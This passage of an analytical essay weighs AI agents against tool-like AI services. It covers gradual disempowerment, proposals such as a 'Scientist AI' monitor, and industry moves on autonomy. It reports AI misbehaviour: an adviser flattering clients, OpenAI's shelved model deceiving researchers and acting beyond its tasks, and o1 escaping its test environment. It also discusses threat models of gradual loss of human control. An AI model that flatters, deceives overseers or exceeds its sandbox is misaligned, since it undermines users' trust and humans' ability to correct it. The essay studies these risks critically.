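An adviser can still control a client by manipulating them, and Drexler proposes a way to remove the incentive to do so. In an invented example, an AI adviser can recommend either a plan worth 10 that the client will accept 50% of the time or a more flattering plan worth 6 that the client will accept 90% of the time.

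| | Sound plan | Flattering plan |
|---|---|---|
| Value if the client accepts | 10 | 6 |
| Chance of acceptance | 0.5 | 0.9 |
| Average result | 5 | 5.4 |

An AI adviser that developers reward for the value of a plan once accepted will recommend the sound plan, because it gains nothing from persuasion. If they reward it for average results instead, it will flatter. But Drexler admits that companies will compete to sell advice, and that the most appealing advice will often sell best. OpenAI's trouble with a chatbot that flattered its users supports his point.

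There are two main replies to Drexler. Alexander (2019), in *Review of Eric Drexler, Reframing Superintelligence*, allowed that services might be safer and easier to control than agents, but worried that malicious people would misuse them. The other reply is that services turn into agents when somebody joins them together. For example, a program can combine a service that plans, another that writes code and a third that runs it into an agent by passing each one's output to the next and repeating the cycle. Hobbyists did roughly this with GPT-4 in 2023. Drexler says that people in a world with comprehensive services could easily build general agents, though he expects they would also have better defences against them.

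### Agents in 2025 and 2026

Gwern's forecast has held up well in software. Coding agents now plan, write and test programs with little supervision, and by default Anthropic no longer asks users to approve every action. Laboratories also compete on autonomy. According to Gangwar (2026), in *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps*, people expected that model to improve especially at handling tasks without human help. *Aren't AIs just tools?*, an online supplement to a 2025 book on the danger of superintelligence, attributes this competition to customer demand for agents.

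The second premise has also held up well. In January 2025 DeepSeek described R1-Zero, a forerunner of its R1 model. The company trained R1-Zero by giving it problems and rewarding correct answers, and the model's score on an American school mathematics competition rose from 15.6 to 71 per cent. Yet a model trained this way can still be a tool, since someone can ask it for a proof, read the proof and stop using it.

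Drexler has so far been wrong about specialization. He expected many systems with narrow tasks, but the same general model now translates, writes code and gives medical advice. His distinction between tactics and strategy does describe coding agents well. Users approved nearly every individual action but rejected many plans, so they delegated the decisions that took the most time to supervise and kept some of the most important ones. A typical coding task also has a definite end, as Drexler's services do.

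The Decoder reported in 2026 that agents barely existed outside software development. Programmers can test code with little effort and restore the previous version if it fails, but a bank can't recall a payment as easily. Gwern's concession about rare disasters may therefore apply to a large part of the economy, at least until agents become more reliable or companies find ways to undo their mistakes.

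### Losing influence with nobody in charge

Even an economy made up entirely of Drexler's services could leave people with little influence. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, describe how this could happen without any machine rebelling. One of the six authors, David Krueger, had co-written the 2020 study of many people delegating to many machines. Their argument has six steps:

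- Economies, cultures and states serve people fairly well, but nothing guarantees that they will.
- People keep them in line deliberately, by voting or choosing what to buy, and also because these systems need human work and thought.
- If machines supply the work and thought, both kinds of influence weaken.
- Where a system already rewards harmful behaviour, machines will pursue the reward more effectively than people did.
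- Influence lost in one system makes it harder to keep influence in the others.
- People may eventually be unable to command resources or affect what happens, and perhaps even to feed themselves.

The argument depends mostly on its second step. Someone can buy coffee because farmers, lorry drivers and baristas benefit from supplying it, and the buyer has money because an employer needs the buyer's work. Consumer spending makes up about 70 per cent of the American economy, and wages have long made up about 60 per cent of national income. If companies no longer need human work, people have less to spend, and production shifts to serve whoever or whatever has the money.

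Governments depend on people in a similar way. Suppose taxes on workers supply 80 per cent of a state's revenue, and a cruel policy would drive a tenth of those workers abroad. The state would lose 8 per cent of its revenue. If companies run by machines paid most of the tax, and workers only 5 per cent, it would lose 0.5 per cent. Police and soldiers can also refuse orders, which machines might not do. Kulveit and colleagues compare such a state to countries that live on oil revenue and so have less need to please their citizens.

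Norway remained democratic after it became rich from oil because its elections, courts and free press were much older than the oil industry. Institutions can outlast the state's economic dependence on its citizens that helped to create them. But Norway still needs its citizens as nurses, soldiers and officials, and no state has yet tried to do without people in those roles.

For culture, the argument is that machines could remove a limit on harmful beliefs. A belief that ruins its followers loses the people who spread it, but machines could keep spreading it. Kulveit and colleagues give a small example from 2023, when Microsoft's Bing chatbot developed a moody and sometimes hostile personality called Sydney. Users posted the conversations online, later models learned from the posts, and other companies' models could then imitate Sydney after a few lines of prompting. The personality did little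 damage, but it spread between companies' models partly because machines copied it so easily.

An obvious remedy, which Susskind suggested in his reply to Acemoglu, is for a government to tax the machines and pay everyone an income. The fifth step is that this might fail, because it would solve an economic problem but make a political one worse. Citizens would depend for their living on a state that no longer depended on them.

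Prosperity might also keep people from noticing that they are losing control. Kulveit and colleagues show one simple model in which wages rise at first as automation spreads, then collapse before it is complete. People might stay comfortable for a long time while machines made more and more of the decisions, and find out how little influence they had only when they needed it.

The last step is the least certain. Machines have human owners, who could use the profits to keep people well fed. Kulveit and colleagues answer that ownership doesn't guarantee power when technology changes quickly, as when industrialists overtook English landowners. But those landowners lost power to other people, and most did not starve. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) objects that such scenarios assume uninterrupted technological progress. AI shows little sign of stalling in late 2026, but a war, an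 electricity shortage or organized public opposition could still interrupt its spread.

The earlier steps are harder to dismiss, and they don't require any one machine to be very autonomous. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) classifies gradual loss of control as a danger that involves many agents and no defining event. Because there may be no single faulty machine to repair, its remedies concern how society adapts to AI and provides for people.

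### What Jordan's and Weyl's designs would change

Jordan's infrastructure has no central machine, so an off switch on any one part would do little to prevent a slow loss of control. His markets could also speed up that loss, because they respond to people who can pay and would respond less to them as their wages fell. If software also did the buying and selling, food and electricity could go wherever machines bid most, and Jordan's Martian observer would still see the market as intelligent.

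Paying musicians and writers for what AI systems take from them, another part of his programme, would help. It would give people an income that didn't come from the state, which avoids the problem with redistribution, and it would preserve the dependence that Kulveit and colleagues consider so important. But developers would pay only while they needed human material. AlphaGo needed human games to begin with, though its successor AlphaGo Zero learned without any.

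Weyl's proposals address the danger more directly. He wants systems that the people affected can understand, and Kulveit and colleagues likewise suggest requiring AI outputs to be highly understandable. The commitments in *How AI Fails Us* include measuring how technology affects the distribution of power. Kulveit and colleagues similarly propose tracking how many major corporate decisions AI systems make and how much money they spend unsupervised.

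Weyl mainly fears a brilliant dictator, and he designs institutions to stop anyone from holding that much power, but gradual disempowerment doesn't require anyone to hold it. A thousand small firms that each replace their staff with AI could have the same effect as one large firm doing so, so decentralization alone would not prevent disempowerment. More participation might not prevent it either. Kulveit and colleagues doubt that direct democracy would serve citizens better in the long run, because it would leave the state more exposed to whatever shapes their opinions. An online consultation like Taiwan's would be vulnerable if persuasive AI systems wrote most of what the participants read.

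Of the critics' commitments, complementarity would do most to prevent a gradual loss of control, because people whose work is necessary can withhold it. It is also the one that competition threatens most. A firm that keeps people in jobs machines can do more cheaply loses profit, while everyone shares the benefit of keeping human influence. Kulveit and colleagues expect any limit on AI to face this difficulty, and say that nobody has a concrete, plausible plan for stopping the loss of control.

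Oddly, one of their own proposals would add more agents, AI delegates that argue for people's interests at the speed of the machines they deal with. That might work, but the delegates would act in politics and business on behalf of people who couldn't follow the details.

### Slow adoption, limited autonomy and machines without goals

In "AI as Normal Technology" (2025), the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor doubted that people would lose control of AI so easily. They distinguished progress in AI methods from the slower work of making products and getting organizations to use them well. Factories took about four decades to benefit fully from electricity, because owners had to rearrange the buildings and the work as well as replace the steam engines. Narayanan and Kapoor expected AI to spread over decades too, and many people's jobs to shift towards specifying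 what machines should do and supervising them.

They share Jordan's interest in ordinary engineering and Shneiderman's in audits, monitoring and fail-safes. Unlike Jordan's argument, theirs doesn't depend on machines remaining poor at reasoning, because their forecast is about adoption. AI's proofs of famous theorems are therefore weaker evidence against their view than against his. The rapid spread of coding agents is a better counterexample, though almost no other trade has adopted agents as quickly, which fits their view.

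Their answer to Gwern is that poorly controlled AI is bad for business. Among driverless car companies, Waymo took more care and prospered, while Cruise lost its Californian permit in 2023 after one of its cars dragged a pedestrian. General Motors stopped funding Cruise's robotaxis the following year. Companies have this incentive to control AI when accidents are visible and regulators can punish them. The incentive is weaker when the harm falls on strangers or builds up slowly, as in gradual disempowerment. People are also bad at supervising machines, as Bainbridge found.

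Margaret Mitchell and three colleagues at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, took a firmer line in "Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not Be Developed" (2025). They argued that the risks to people grow as users hand over more control. They recalled a false alarm in 1980, when American computers showed more than 2,000 Soviet missiles on the way. Officers found the mistake by checking other warning systems, but a fully autonomous system might have launched a response.

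Mitchell and her colleagues' position is close to Shneiderman's, but they rank agents on the kind of one-dimensional scale he wanted to replace. They also object only to the top level, where a system can write and run its own code beyond the limits its developers set. This makes their proposal easier to accept but harder to enforce, because coding agents already write and run code routinely, so enforcement depends on whether those limits hold.

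Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of neural networks, led a more ambitious proposal. "Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks" (2025) describes a "Scientist AI" with no goals of its own in the world. One part would produce theories that might explain the data, and the other would answer questions by weighing those theories and would state how uncertain each answer was. Jordan had complained that AI systems handle uncertainty badly, and handling it would be central to this design. Unlike Jordan, Bengio thinks superintelligence is a serious enough prospect to plan for.

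A Scientist AI could also check other machines, by estimating the chance that an action will cause harm and blocking it if the chance is too high. This answers Gwern's point about delay, because if each check took six seconds, the 50-step task would take 55 minutes instead of 550. However, a machine would then approve the steps, and people would set only the acceptable level of risk. The proposal also keeps the agents and, if it works, makes their autonomy safer. That aim differs from the critics' and is perhaps more realistic.

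*Aren't AIs just tools?* raises a doubt about all such designs. It argues that developers can't make an AI a docile tool just by wanting it to be one, because training a system to solve harder problems also makes it more driven. Its example is OpenAI's o1 model, which got out of its test environment to fix a broken test. One incident can't show that every capable system will behave this way, but Bengio's team has to prove that a system can become extremely capable without acquiring goals.

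### Microsoft's code and OpenAI's shelved model

Some companies have begun to say that they want less autonomy. Mustafa Suleyman, a co-founder of DeepMind who now heads Microsoft AI, announced a superintelligence team and promised a "humanist" superintelligence that would be subordinate and controllable, according to dig.watch's *Suleyman sets limits for safer superintelligence at Microsoft*. Microsoft's *Frontier Governance Framework* (2026) lists "advanced autonomy", the ability to complete expert-level tasks alone, among the risks the company tracks. OpenAI included something very similar in its definition of success in 2018.

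In September 2026 Microsoft published a draft of Microsoft AI's *Humanist AI Code of Conduct* for public comment. THE Journal's *Microsoft Drafts AI Code of Conduct, Emphasizes Human Control* (2026) reported that the code ranks human control above capability, autonomy and finishing a task. Models must accept being shut down and fail at a task rather than work around the rules. Suleyman called the code a constitution of sorts for future models, according to Reuters' *Microsoft Drafts Code Of Conduct To Keep Its AI Under Human Control* (2026).

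That ranking is close to what Shneiderman had asked for, though he didn't think control had to come at the expense of automation. Microsoft has given up little for it so far. The company had not yet used the draft in training, and Revell (2026) reports in *Microsoft unveils code of conduct for AI models as safety concerns mount* that the 37 pages are meant to guide development from 2027. The code also has a large gap because it doesn't cover the models Microsoft hosts for other companies, as Hennis (2026) points out in *Microsoft's AI Code Of Conduct Puts You Second*. Customers who find a Microsoft model too cautious may therefore be able to rent a competitor's model through Microsoft.

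OpenAI gave up more two weeks later, when it confirmed that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to launch in October, because the model "didn't quite meet the bar" for safety (Ray, 2026, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn't Quite Meet the Bar'*). Gangwar, citing *The Wall Street Journal*, says that in tests the model tried to deceive researchers and did things outside its assigned tasks. So a leading laboratory did hold back a more autonomous product despite competitive pressure. In *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026), OpenAI said that its stricter requirements were slowing its releases.

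But OpenAI delayed the race more than it changed direction. It had released GPT-6 Astra earlier in September, and it released GPT-6.2 Astra in November. It objected to the shelved model's disobedience, and few customers would pay for an agent that lies to them. Safety and profit both favored shelving the model, as Narayanan and Kapoor would expect. The decision is much weaker evidence of what a laboratory would do with an agent that behaved well, sold well and left its users with nothing to decide.

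Companies can therefore choose their aim to some extent, most easily when the choice costs little or when customers want it too. Rules that bind every competitor make more choice possible. Regulators still require two pilots on large airliners, although Gwern doubts that human pilots make flying safer. Because the rule applies to every airline, none loses passengers to a cheaper rival that flies without pilots. Aircraft are easier to regulate than AI agents, however, because they are easy to inspect and have to land somewhere. An agent can run in any country that allows it, and no regulator can withdraw a model once a company has published its weights.
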